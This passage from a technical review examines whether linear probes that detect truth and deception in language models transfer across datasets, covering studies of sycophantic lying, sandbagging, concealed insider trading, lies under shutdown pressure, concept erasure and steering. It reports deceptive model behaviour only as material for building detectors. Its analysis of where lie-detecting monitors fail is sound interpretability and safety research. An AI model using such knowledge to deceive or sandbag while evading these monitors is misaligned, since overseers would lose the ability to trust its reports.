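| Factual truth alone, (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Trained on all three, (0, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The example reproduces both of Ying and colleagues' main findings. A probe trained on ordinary statements performs near chance on the two kinds of lie, and a joint probe works on all three datasets. But the joint probe gives factual truth no weight. Truth is the feature that changes sign here, so it cancels out, as a nuisance feature does in Marks and Tegmark's pairs. On a fourth dataset that differed only in factual truth, the joint probe would perform at chance. Real activations may not look like this, and Ying and colleagues used a mix with more ordinary statements than inverted ones, but their result doesn't rule out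 the possibility that they do.

A probe trained on everything except sycophancy would have been more informative. In the closest result they report, probes trained on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements scored 0.62 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. They infer that detecting sycophantic lying reliably still requires training on it, and warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

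Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven of their question-answering tasks and tested it on each. It performed about as well as the sum of the weight vectors from seven separately trained probes, and both did slightly worse than probes trained on the target task. Azizian and colleagues take this as support for orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added. But vectors interfere destructively only when they point in partly opposite directions. If all seven probes had learned one shared direction t, their sum would be 7t, which ranks items exactly as t does.

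If the tasks are equally large and the model is right equally often on each, the joint difference-of-means direction is the average of the separate ones, whatever the angles between them. This holds approximately for logistic regression with a strong penalty. A match between joint and summed probes is therefore equally consistent with one truth direction and with seven.

If the model is right more often on some tasks than on others, a jointly trained probe also learns differences between the tasks. Suppose the model answers 90% of arithmetic problems and 30% of trivia questions correctly, with equal numbers of each. Arithmetic then supplies 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones. The joint difference of means therefore includes 0.625 times the vector from the mean trivia activation to the mean arithmetic activation. That component doesn't separate right answers from wrong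 ones within either task, and it may add noise to the scores. It could be large in Azizian and colleagues' data, where activations cluster mainly by task.

### Leaving out a kind of task

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test that left the target dataset out of training. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, their logistic regression probe averaged 54% on eight datasets after training on TruthfulQA alone, and 69% after training on 41 datasets from other kinds of task. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 65%, and a classifier based on the answer's probability gave 61%.

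The table gives the logistic regression accuracy on each test dataset, first when the training data excludes every dataset of the same task type and then when it includes the target datasets.

| Test dataset | Kind of task | Left out | Included | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Question answering | 63.9 | 67.3 | 3.4 |
| TriviaQA | Question answering | 71.4 | 74.5 | 3.1 |
| SciQ | Question answering | 76.9 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
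| XSum | Summarisation | 64.0 | 90.2 | 26.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Summarisation | 80.7 | 95.9 | 15.2 |
| Story Cloze | Sentence completion | 70.7 | 73.0 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 64.4 | 73.8 | 9.4 |
| CoPA | Sentence completion | 62.0 | 75.0 | 13.0 |

On question answering, including the target dataset in training added only three to six points, so probes trained on other kinds of task had already learned most of what this kind of probe learns with target data. More than half of the total gain came from the two summarisation datasets, and that part may have little to do with truth. Where a dataset had only one reference answer, Liu and colleagues mostly had GPT-4-turbo write the false alternatives, so a probe trained on labelled summaries could learn to distinguish human writing from machine writing. In line with this, fine-tuning the whole model on the same data gave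 96% on XSum and 99% on the news articles, but only 74% on Story Cloze.

The same cue could also inflate scores on the left-out datasets. If false answers written by a language model appear in both the training and the test tasks, leaving out a dataset doesn't remove the cue. Accuracy is safer evidence on datasets whose wrong answers came from other answer options, where it ranged from 62% to 77%.

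The truth direction that Liu and colleagues found also spans multiple layers. They first trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They then picked the most accurate heads for each of the 41 training datasets, usually one or two per dataset, and trained the final probe on the joined outputs of all the chosen heads. This probe can put weight on one head that works for arithmetic and another that works for news, so it can easily learn a sum of dataset-specific directions.

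The effect of adding tasks is better evidence for a shared direction. Average accuracy on the left-out tasks generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14. Cutting the training data from 800 items per dataset to 10 (about 32,800 to 410 in total) barely changed accuracy, though their method also used 100 labelled items per dataset to choose the heads. A shared direction would explain the rise, because each new task should help average out the nuisance features of the others. If the probe were learning a sum of unrelated directions, a new task should help only when it happens to resemble the target, but a larger collection is more likely to contain such a task. Both effects could therefore contribute to the rise.

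Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found that more training data can improve lie-detection probes even without new families of falsehoods. As they increased the training sample to as many as 153,000 transcripts, all from the same 28 families, the probes became better at detecting agents that were carrying out hidden tasks. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that uses many layers and tokens, so it may need more data than a linear probe. The agents' transcripts are also much longer than the short answers in Liu and colleagues' study.

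Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge correctness, using the same training tasks. They applied the original model's logistic regression probe, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on the left-out tasks rose from 69% to 75%. Fine-tuning increased the separation between correct and incorrect answers along the probe's original direction, which one wouldn't expect if that direction were only an accident of the probe's training data.

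### Leaving out one of seven tasks

Azizian and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They left out each of their seven tasks in turn and trained on the other six. Every time, the probe had a substantially lower AUROC than one trained on the left-out task. At the default threshold, the probes trained on the other tasks still accepted more of the correct answers (52% on average) than of the wrong ones (34%). If the scores of correct and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63, though averaging over tasks makes this figure rough. The error rates varied widely, and the 80th percentile of the share of wrong answers accepted was 69%. The threshold was therefore probably wrong for some tasks, in addition to any problem with the probe's direction.

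Next they tested whether any weighting of the other six probes would work on the target. They restricted the target probe's weights to

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

where θ₁ to θ₆ are the probes for the other tasks, and fitted the six coefficients on labelled target items. The result was still worse than an unrestricted target-trained probe, and they concluded that the target direction lies outside the subspace spanned by the others.

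This tests the source probes more strictly than only leaving out a task, because the target labels can correct a wrong sign or a bad weighting. Combining the probes should also strengthen any direction they share. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own unrelated vector of length 2, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. Each probe then has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared direction, while the sum of all six has a cosine of 0.77. The combination still fell short, which is evidence against a strong shared component in these six probes.

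The restricted probe's worse performance doesn't show that the model lacks a shared direction. The unrestricted probe has 3,584 weights and can also use nuisance features of the target, which the restricted probe's six coefficients mostly cannot, so it could do better even if a shared direction existed. The geometric claim is even weaker, because almost any fitted vector lies outside a six-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional space. A second probe for one of the six tasks, trained on a new sample, would also lie outside it.

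Azizian and colleagues also tried a mixture of probes, in which a gating layer routes each activation vector among 16 small neural networks. After training on six tasks, it did no better than a linear probe on the seventh, even when they chose its settings by its score on the seventh. They infer that the probe's architecture isn't the limitation. That seems right for these six tasks, but a more flexible probe doesn't remove nuisance features from its training data, and the gate wasn't trained on any items from the new task.

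### Why the two results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare a probe tested on a left-out dataset with guessing and with asking the model, while Azizian and colleagues compare it with a probe trained on the left-out dataset itself. Liu and colleagues' probes also do worse than probes trained on the left-out dataset, by ten points on average, and Azizian and colleagues' probes seem to do modestly better than chance.

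The labels differ too, since Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers and Liu and colleagues did not. A probe for the model's own correctness may detect how hard a question is, and what makes a word problem hard may have little in common with what makes a biology question hard. This would explain why Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred among the three factual recall tasks but not to mathematics, whether or not the model has a general representation of truth.

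Six is also a small number of training tasks. The accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probes kept rising as the number of kinds of training task grew well beyond one or two, and when biology is the task left out, none of the other six covers biology. Azizian and colleagues had only seven tasks in total, and more might have narrowed the gap they found.

The choice of layer is a weaker candidate for explaining the conflicting results. Azizian and colleagues probed only late layers, whereas Ying and colleagues found the best transfer at intermediate ones. Liu and colleagues used attention heads from any depth, which beat whole-layer activations by at least three points. Model size can't explain why Liu's and Azizian's results conflict, since both groups used models of roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters. Ying and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model for their main results but found a similar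 pattern in the smaller Llama.

Label type and the number of tasks seem to me the most likely causes, but neither group varied them independently. Training on many datasets of the model's own answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each, would separate their effects.

### Leaving out kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working with the AI company Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled responses in 12 settings that put models under pressure to lie, such as playing a company spokesperson or facing shutdown for playing chess too well. To find out what a model believed, they first asked it the question neutrally. A language model then judged whether the answer under pressure was a lie.

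Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied in a given transcript, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half. On the kinds included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the kinds left out, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. A detector trained on cases where the model falsely denied being able to draw with text characters worked well on cases where it deliberately played chess badly. In both, the model pretends to be less capable than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

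These detectors are not linear probes, and fine-tuning changes the model's own activations, so their failure can't show whether the original model had a shared direction. It does show that a method much more flexible than a linear probe can learn features specific to the kinds of lie it was trained on. The fine-tuned model of Liu and colleagues did better, averaging 78% accuracy on left-out tasks against about 70% for the probes, so flexible methods don't always fail this way. The labels may account for some of the difference. The judge changed about a quarter of the original labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data and 46% of those for one kind of sycophancy. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model playing a role may hold different beliefs while it does so, in which case some of the statements labeled as lies would not be lies.

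In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared a single probe for all kinds of deception with probes matched to each kind. They trained the probes on the same simple facts under honest and deceptive system prompts, and varied the prompts to target 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They left the last five tokens of each fact out of the training data so that the probes would learn the instruction to deceive rather than whether the statement was true. They tested the probes on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B.

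| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.689 | |
| One probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |
| Target-trained probe | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten | |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that a detector should target a particular kind of deception. But they trained their universal probe on a single pair of prompts, and chose it because it did best on 150 validation items from three of the ten test datasets. A probe trained on all the prompts together might or might not have done better. The figure for matched probes is also optimistic, because for each dataset they picked the matched probe that scored best on that same dataset.

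They ran two checks on this selection. A probe chosen on half of a dataset ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the preferences are fairly stable within a dataset. On synthetic datasets with a known kind of deception, the matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 by chance. Matching therefore works better than chance, but for the other 8 kinds at least three other probes did better.

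The probes' scores also fell into groups. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, while the counterfeiting probe's scores did not group with any others. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the 16 prompts correspond to fewer than 16 underlying directions. Even the best matched probes scored about 0.2 below probes trained on the target datasets. This gap could reflect missing shared directions, nuisance features in the targets, or the difference between simple facts recited under instruction and a model's own lies.

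## Fitting probes after removing topic variance

Researchers who suspect that a probe has learned nuisance features of its source dataset can test this without collecting new data. They remove part of the activation space and refit the probe on the same source labels.

Suppose a source-trained probe fails on the target, but a second one succeeds after the researcher removes some directions from the activations. Removing directions adds no information, so the source data must already have contained a direction that separates true from false in both datasets. If P is the projection that removes the directions, the second probe's score is w · (Px), which equals (Pw) · x. The second probe is therefore equivalent to using the direction Pw in the full space, which the unrestricted fit could have produced but did not.

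In the earlier example, logistic regression tilts away from a nuisance feature and its AUROC on the target is only 0.72. Suppose that all of the nuisance variance along u comes from topic, with the statements on each topic clustered around a different point along u. Subtracting each topic's average activation from the source statements then removes the variance along u, so logistic regression settles on (1, 0) and its AUROC on the target rises to 0.87.

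When removing topic variance makes a probe transfer to a new dataset, the strength of the evidence for a shared truth representation depends on how the researcher chose what to remove. The evidence is stronger if that choice never used the target labels, because all the information about truth then comes from the source labels. If the researcher tried many removals and kept the one that worked on the target dataset, the target labels also influenced the result.

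### A topic mean and two truth directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, used this idea to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They described the activation vector a at the end of a statement as a sum of three parts:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, with the affirmative and negated statements on a topic counted as separate datasets. A statement's truth value shifts its activation along the general truth direction t_G in the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not". The direction t_P also separates true from false statements, but the shift along it reverses under negation.

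True affirmative statements therefore lie at μ + t_G + t_P, and true negated ones at μ + t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its AUROC depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²,

so the ranking is upside down whenever t_P is the longer of the two. This is the invented example with means (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first coordinate is t_G and the second is t_P.

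For the city statements, t_P may be the association feature that Marks and Tegmark suspected, because the product τp is +1 when the sentence names the right country and −1 when it names the wrong one, whether or not the sentence is negated. If so, the two-dimensional truth subspace contains one truth direction and one nuisance direction.

To estimate the two directions, Bürger and colleagues subtract μ from each activation, which gives a centred vector ã, and then choose t_G and t_P by least squares, minimising

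Σ |ã − τ t_G − τp t_P|².

When half of the statements are affirmative and half negated, setting the derivatives to zero gives t_G as the average of τã and t_P as the average of τpã. So t_G is half the difference between the mean of the true statements and the mean of the false ones, with both polarities pooled.

If every dataset also has as many true statements as false ones, centring does not change t_G, because each μ enters the average equally often with a plus and a minus sign. Centring matters when the labels are unbalanced. In the earlier example of a model that answers 90% of arithmetic problems and 30% of trivia questions correctly, subtracting each task's own average removes the component that runs from trivia to arithmetic. If the two tasks share a truth direction m, with right answers at +m and wrong ones at −m, the difference of means after centring is 1.25m instead of 2m, so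 it still points along m.

The classifier built on this model is TTPD, short for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. A researcher trains it in four steps:

1. Centre the training activations dataset by dataset, fit t_G and t_P, and keep only t_G.
2. Train a logistic regression on the original, uncentred activations to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, and keep its weight vector as a negation direction.
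3. Project each uncentred activation onto t_G and onto the negation direction, which turns thousands of numbers into two.
4. Train a second logistic regression on those two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

The negation direction used here, which is distinct from t_P, indicates whether a sentence is negated, regardless of its truth value. The threshold along t_G can therefore differ between affirmative and negated sentences. Classifying a statement on a new topic does not require labels from that topic or the topic's average activation.

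sciai-lab's *Truth is Universal*, the code repository for the work, tests TTPD against logistic regression and Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) on unseen topics, on unseen types of statement and on lies that the model itself tells. For simple statements, the published abstract of Bürger and colleagues gives an accuracy of 94%. An earlier abstract gives 95%, with a lead of 12 points over a previous approach.

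The test on the model's own lies is further from the training data. It uses 52 scenarios that give Llama-3-8B-Instruct some reason to lie, and the first author sorted the replies by hand into honest ones and lies. TTPD classified 95% of them correctly, with a spread of 2 points, compared with 79% for logistic regression (spread of 8) and 73% for Contrast Consistent Search (spread of 12). The abstract of an earlier version gave TTPD's accuracy on real-world lies as 82%, 11 points above the previous approach, so TTPD was ahead in both versions but by different margins.

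TTPD and logistic regression were trained on the same labels, so a lack of signal in the training statements cannot explain why logistic regression was 16 points less accurate. The gap fits probe overfitting well, but it doesn't show that topic variance was the cause, because TTPD also replaces a fitted weight vector with a difference of means and reduces the final classifier to two inputs. A misplaced threshold could also account for some of the gap, since it is measured in accuracy.

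As with other probes trained on a mix, t_G's success on both affirmative and negated statements doesn't show that it is a single feature, since it could be the average of two unrelated directions. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a combination of several features. Their case rests on t_G generalizing from the simple sentences used to fit it to new topics, new sentence types, other closing punctuation and the 52 scenarios. This kind of generalization has limits, though. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending on a lie but poorly to longer formats.

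### Polarity in smaller and larger models

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) repeated the polarity analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false) and left whole facts out of training. The direction fitted on affirmative statements scored 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, computed from the sum of the affirmative and negated differences of means, scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

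The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If the two are equally long, then t_G and t_P are at right angles and the cosine is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²),

which makes t_P about 1.56 times as long as t_G. A clearly negative cosine also counts against the idea that the model stores the truth of affirmative and negated statements in two unrelated directions, since those would be roughly perpendicular. Some feature must be running in opposite directions in the two sets.

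Vicidomini then looked for the main direction of variation without using polarity labels. He took pairs of sentences that differ only in truth value, subtracted one activation vector from the other to cancel the topic exactly, and computed the direction along which these differences are largest. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, as the model above predicts. Affirmative pairs differ by 2(t_G + t_P) and negated pairs by 2(t_G − t_P). When the squared variation is summed, the cross terms cancel, leaving |t_G|² along one axis and |t_P|² along the other, so the main direction follows the longer vector. Even after a researcher removes all topic variance, the direction with the most remaining variation can therefore be the one that inverts on new data.

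Removing topic variance also did not produce a single direction that worked well on every dataset. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini's single direction scored 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of TruthfulQA and CounterFact, which contains true and altered facts, it scored 0.638, compared with 0.841. He concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. The mixture may also contain pairs whose sentences differ in more than truth, and a method that looks for the largest differences would pick up those differences too.

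If Bao and colleagues are right that probes fail on negated statements because the models are weaker, a researcher working with a capable model needs no special method for handling polarity. Their tests measured transfer and not t_P, but the formula above connects the two. It suggests that t_G is longer than t_P in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where the probes transferred to negated statements, and shorter in Llama-2-7B, where they did not.

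That leaves open whether Llama-2-7B has a short t_G or none. For a more direct measurement, they divided the variance between the true and false averages by the variance within each class at every layer, pooling each topic's affirmative, negated and compound statements. Pooling polarities largely cancels t_P out of the difference between the true and false averages, so the ratio mostly reflects t_G. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio peaked only for the Spanish vocabulary topic and showed minimal separation on the others, which is some evidence that the model's shared direction is weak or missing. Llama-3.1-8B has a clear best layer.

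Bao and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, with no separate polarity direction, on affirmative and negated statements together in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes scored above chance on all the sentences that join two facts with "and" or "or", though they did worse with "or" on three of the topics. This suggests that including negations in the training data provides much of the benefit of TTPD's explicit model of polarity, although the test was easier than one on a held-out topic because its sentences reused facts from the training data.

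### Choosing among principal components

Bürger and colleagues knew in advance which nuisance variable they wanted to separate from truth, but for most pairs of source and target datasets that variable is unknown. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether some small part of the activation space supports transfer, regardless of what it encodes.

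Principal components are perpendicular directions computed from a set of data points without using labels. The first is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation. Yoo and Skapars computed them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layer 15 activations, averaged over the reply, for a source dataset of role-played deception. They kept the top 100 and trained logistic regression probes to separate deceptive replies from honest ones.

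They tested the probes on three other kinds of deception. In two, a model playing a trader hides insider trading, either in a report or when someone asks it to confirm what it did. In the third, the model sandbags. A probe trained on the source data using the full activations scored 0.874 on the confirmations, which left little room for improvement, so the argument depends on the other two targets.

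| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by a language-model judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The target-trained scores show that the top 100 source components contain enough information to separate the target's classes. To find a useful subset, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search. They trained a probe on the source labels using each of the 100 components alone and kept the component whose probe had the best AUROC on the target. They then added whichever remaining component raised the AUROC most, and repeated this until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. To avoid testing on the items that guided the search, they ran it on four fifths of the target dataset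 and scored the probe on the remaining fifth.

On average, the searches stopped at 15 components for the insider trading report, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The probe's weights were fitted only to role-play labels, but on the two harder targets its AUROC rose by 0.22 and 0.23 and came close to that of a probe trained on the target.

So the result shows only that the role-play data can produce a direction that ranks the other kinds of deception well. The search isn't a usable method, because it needs labelled target items, and a researcher who has those can train on them directly.

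The AUROC of 0.83 on sandbagging is also weaker evidence for a shared deception feature than it looks, because a search that uses target labels can reach it by selecting components whose signs match by chance. Suppose 100 uncorrelated components each separate the target's classes slightly, with class averages 0.36 standard deviations apart, so that one component alone has an AUROC of 0.60. Suppose also that the direction of each effect in the source is random, so a source-trained probe gives each component the right sign for the target about half the time. A probe that gives all 100 components weights of equal size will usually score between 0.40 and 0.60 on the target, because the right and wrong signs roughly cancel. If the search keeps 14 components with the right sign, the probe reaches Φ(0.36 × √14 / √2), or 0.83, although no component encodes anything common to the two datasets.

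Running the same search with shuffled source labels would show how much of the gain depends on the source. Yoo and Skapars remark that it is perhaps unsurprising that a transferable subspace exists when the method is fully linear.

They did try simpler rules for finding the components. Choosing the same number of components by variance matched the greedy search only on the confirmations and did much worse on the other two targets. Variance measures how much the role-play activations spread along an axis, and that spread can come from things unrelated to deception, such as setting, length or style. Vicidomini's leading direction failed as a general truth direction for much the same reason.

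Keeping only the components with the largest weights in the source-trained probe did no better than using the full activations. A component gets a large weight because it separates honest from deceptive role-play, and surface features of the role-play dataset can do that just as well as deception can. Selecting by weight therefore keeps the features that made the original probe fail.

Yoo and Skapars also ranked components by their weight in a target-trained probe and then refitted on the source. This worked on the insider trading report but scored below chance on sandbagging. A large weight means that a component matters in the target, but it doesn't determine the component's sign in the source. When the refitted probe scores below 0.5, components that matter for sandbagging must point the other way in role-play. This is direct evidence that features reverse between the two datasets, as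 in the coin-toss example.

Their best evidence for a shared signal comes from selecting components without target labels. For each component, they gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. No rating exceeded 6. They repeated the rating and kept the 19 components that received a 6 both times.

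A probe restricted to these 19 components scored 0.881 on the insider trading report, which closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy search. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap. It beat a probe on the other 81 components on every target, and it beat the top 19 components by variance by a wide margin on the two harder targets. Five components appeared in the greedy selections for more than one target, and three of them were among the judge's 19. A random draw of 19 components from 100 would include at least three of those five about 5% of the time.

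The coin-toss explanation can't account for the judge's success on the insider trading report, because the judge never saw whether a component had the right sign there. For that target, the source-trained probe evidently missed a signal in its own training data. The sandbagging result is too small to support the same conclusion. Both results come from one model, one layer and one source dataset, and Yoo and Skapars used a layer that Ying and colleagues had already found to give the best transfer between datasets.

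### Topic skew in a steering vector

Topic can also contaminate a direction that a researcher adds to the activations instead of reading from them. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately planting a nuisance, so they knew what a clean result should look like.

The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests methods for making a model's text express a given concept. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size for each experiment. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' mean activations from the target concept's mean activation. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic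 direction, so topic accounted for about 72% of its squared length. Its benchmark score, which combines the strength of the concept in the text with fluency and relevance to the instruction, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of a possible 2.

Their repair uses the covariance of several concepts. Write δ_c for the mean of concept c relative to the average of all the means, and Σ_c for the covariance within that concept. The scatter of the concept is S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ. For a target concept t, they form

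A = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other concepts. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues span the directions in which the target varies much more than the others do. Xenos and colleagues project δ_t onto that subspace and steer with the result. They had no need for topic labels, because a topic direction along which all the concepts vary gets a low eigenvalue.

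On the skewed data, the projected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and a score of 0.543, which was 88% of its score on balanced data. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583. The vector built from means had picked up the topic, and a projection estimated from the same skewed examples removed most of it. The overfitting explanation predicts this pattern for probes.

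The method doesn't carry over directly to a truth probe, though, because true and false are only two classes. Their means lie at equal distances on either side of the midpoint, so δ_true = −δ_false and both scatters contain the same term δδᵀ. With r = 1, these terms cancel and leave

A = Σ_true − Σ_false.

If both classes have the same covariance, as in the Gaussian model, A is zero and all subspaces are equally good. Choosing a projection therefore requires either a difference in how much true and false statements vary or other classes that share the nuisance features, such as classes from labelled datasets for unrelated properties.

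Xenos and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their benchmarks, where they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.8 without steering, 58.7 when the prompt asked for truthful answers, and 80.3 with steering. This shows that the vector changed what the model wrote, not that it can detect truth across datasets. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, likewise classes the method as general behavioural steering and not as direct evidence of fewer hallucinations.

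### Probes in persona coordinates

A subspace estimated from the source dataset can reflect features specific to that dataset. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) avoids this by estimating the subspace without the source or target dataset. Mahadik and Skapars assume that a language model produces text by taking on a persona, and that deceptive text from different settings comes from similar personas.

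For deception, Mahadik and Skapars instructed Llama 3.2-3B to answer as each of 16 characters. Eight were deceptive, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven were honest, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker, and one was a default assistant. Each character had two versions of its instructions and, under both, answered the same ten questions, which invited the model to leave something out. They averaged the layer 14 activations over the words of each answer, then over each character's answers, to get one vector per character. They subtracted the mean of the 16 vectors, which removes what all the answers have in common, and computed the principal components of the result. The first component, computed without labels, separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group.

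This first component already worked as a classifier, without training, on several datasets of deceptive replies. Mahadik and Skapars then projected each dataset's activations onto the first three persona components and trained logistic regression probes on those three numbers. They did the same for sycophancy, using characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser, and tested everything on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets.

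For most pairs of source and target datasets, probes trained on persona components transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where transfer had been poor. Some probes lost accuracy on their own dataset, and transfer got worse for a few pairs where it had been good. For sycophancy, probes on the full activations had transferred within two groups of datasets but failed between them, and projecting onto the persona components helped mainly between the groups. Components built from the deceptive and sycophantic characters together improved transfer across the two behaviours for many pairs. Results on Llama 3-8B were broadly similar.

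One would expect this pattern if the full probe relies partly on features specific to its training dataset. Projecting those features out would then lower performance on that dataset and raise it on others. The projected probe also has only three weights and an offset to fit, so it can hardly fit noise, and any three reasonable directions would share that advantage. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared the joint components with random subspaces and with the principal components of the datasets.

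Results for individual pairs can be noisy because the test sets held between 22 and 201 items. An AUROC of 0.8 estimated from 22 balanced items has a standard error of about 0.10. A pair with an unusually low raw score will also tend to improve under any new method, because its low score is partly due to chance. The improvement across most pairs is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the largest gains.

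The persona components used no target labels, so they don't share the weakness of the greedy search. They depend instead on a researcher's judgement about what different kinds of deception have in common, expressed through a list of characters and a set of questions. If the honest characters also wrote longer or more formal answers than the deceptive ones, the first component would reflect length and formality too.

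### Signals that projection cannot recover

All of these methods learn the link between activations and truth from the source labels, so they can't learn a link that is missing from the source data, whichever subspace they use. In the invented example with means (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), the source activations give no information about the coordinate that separates the target classes, so a source-trained probe scores 0.5 on the target after any removal, apart from chance variation. This can happen even if a target-trained probe scores well inside the source's principal components. That score shows that the source activations vary along the directions that matter in the target, but they could do so for reasons unrelated to truth.

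A probe that generalizes after the removal is therefore evidence for probe overfitting, but one that still fails may do so because the shared direction is missing or because the researcher removed the wrong part. Another possibility is that some of the truth signal is specific to each domain, since Ying and colleagues describe truth directions as lying on a spectrum from general to specific. A projection that keeps only what several domains share will discard a domain's own truth signal along with its nuisance features, which might be why the persona probes did worse on their home data.

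Projecting out topic directions can also remove the truth signal. INLP and LEACE, two concept-erasure methods, do this deliberately, but it can happen by accident when truth and topic point in similar directions. In the Gaussian model with identity covariance and a truth vector of length 2, the best AUROC is 0.998. If the truth vector has a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, removing the topic direction leaves 53% of the truth vector's length, and the AUROC falls to 0.93. If the two directions coincide, no truth signal remains and the AUROC is 0.5.

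Subtracting topic averages removes less, because it takes out only the differences between topics and keeps the variation within each one. If every topic contains both true and false statements, the difference between true and false survives, even when the topic averages differ along the truth direction. The method fails when topic and label coincide, as when one dataset consists entirely of popular misconceptions and another entirely of textbook facts. Each dataset's average then includes its truth value, so subtracting the averages removes everything that distinguished true from false and leaves the probe no truth signal to learn.

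## Erasing truth directions and steering along them

With concept erasure, a researcher removes the truth signal for one kind of statement, rather than removing topic as in the last section, and trains new probes to see whether they can still detect truth in other kinds. If erasing the signal for empirical statements also makes truth undetectable in fictional ones, the two kinds shared a direction, but if new probes detect fictional truth as well as before, its signal lies at least partly elsewhere.

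Ying and colleagues used erasure to argue that language models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work on all kinds of truth to those that work on only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. If they are right, a missing shared representation and probe overfitting can both explain failed transfer, each for different pairs of datasets.

### Iterative nullspace projection

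Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, and call its weight vector w.
2. Subtract from every activation vector x its component along w, which gives x − (w·x / |w|²) w. That classifier now gives every item the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations. Its weight vector is at right angles to w.
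4. Repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the more common label.

A linear classifier initially separated the word vectors of male-associated and female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classification accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so INLP hides information from linear probes without deleting it.

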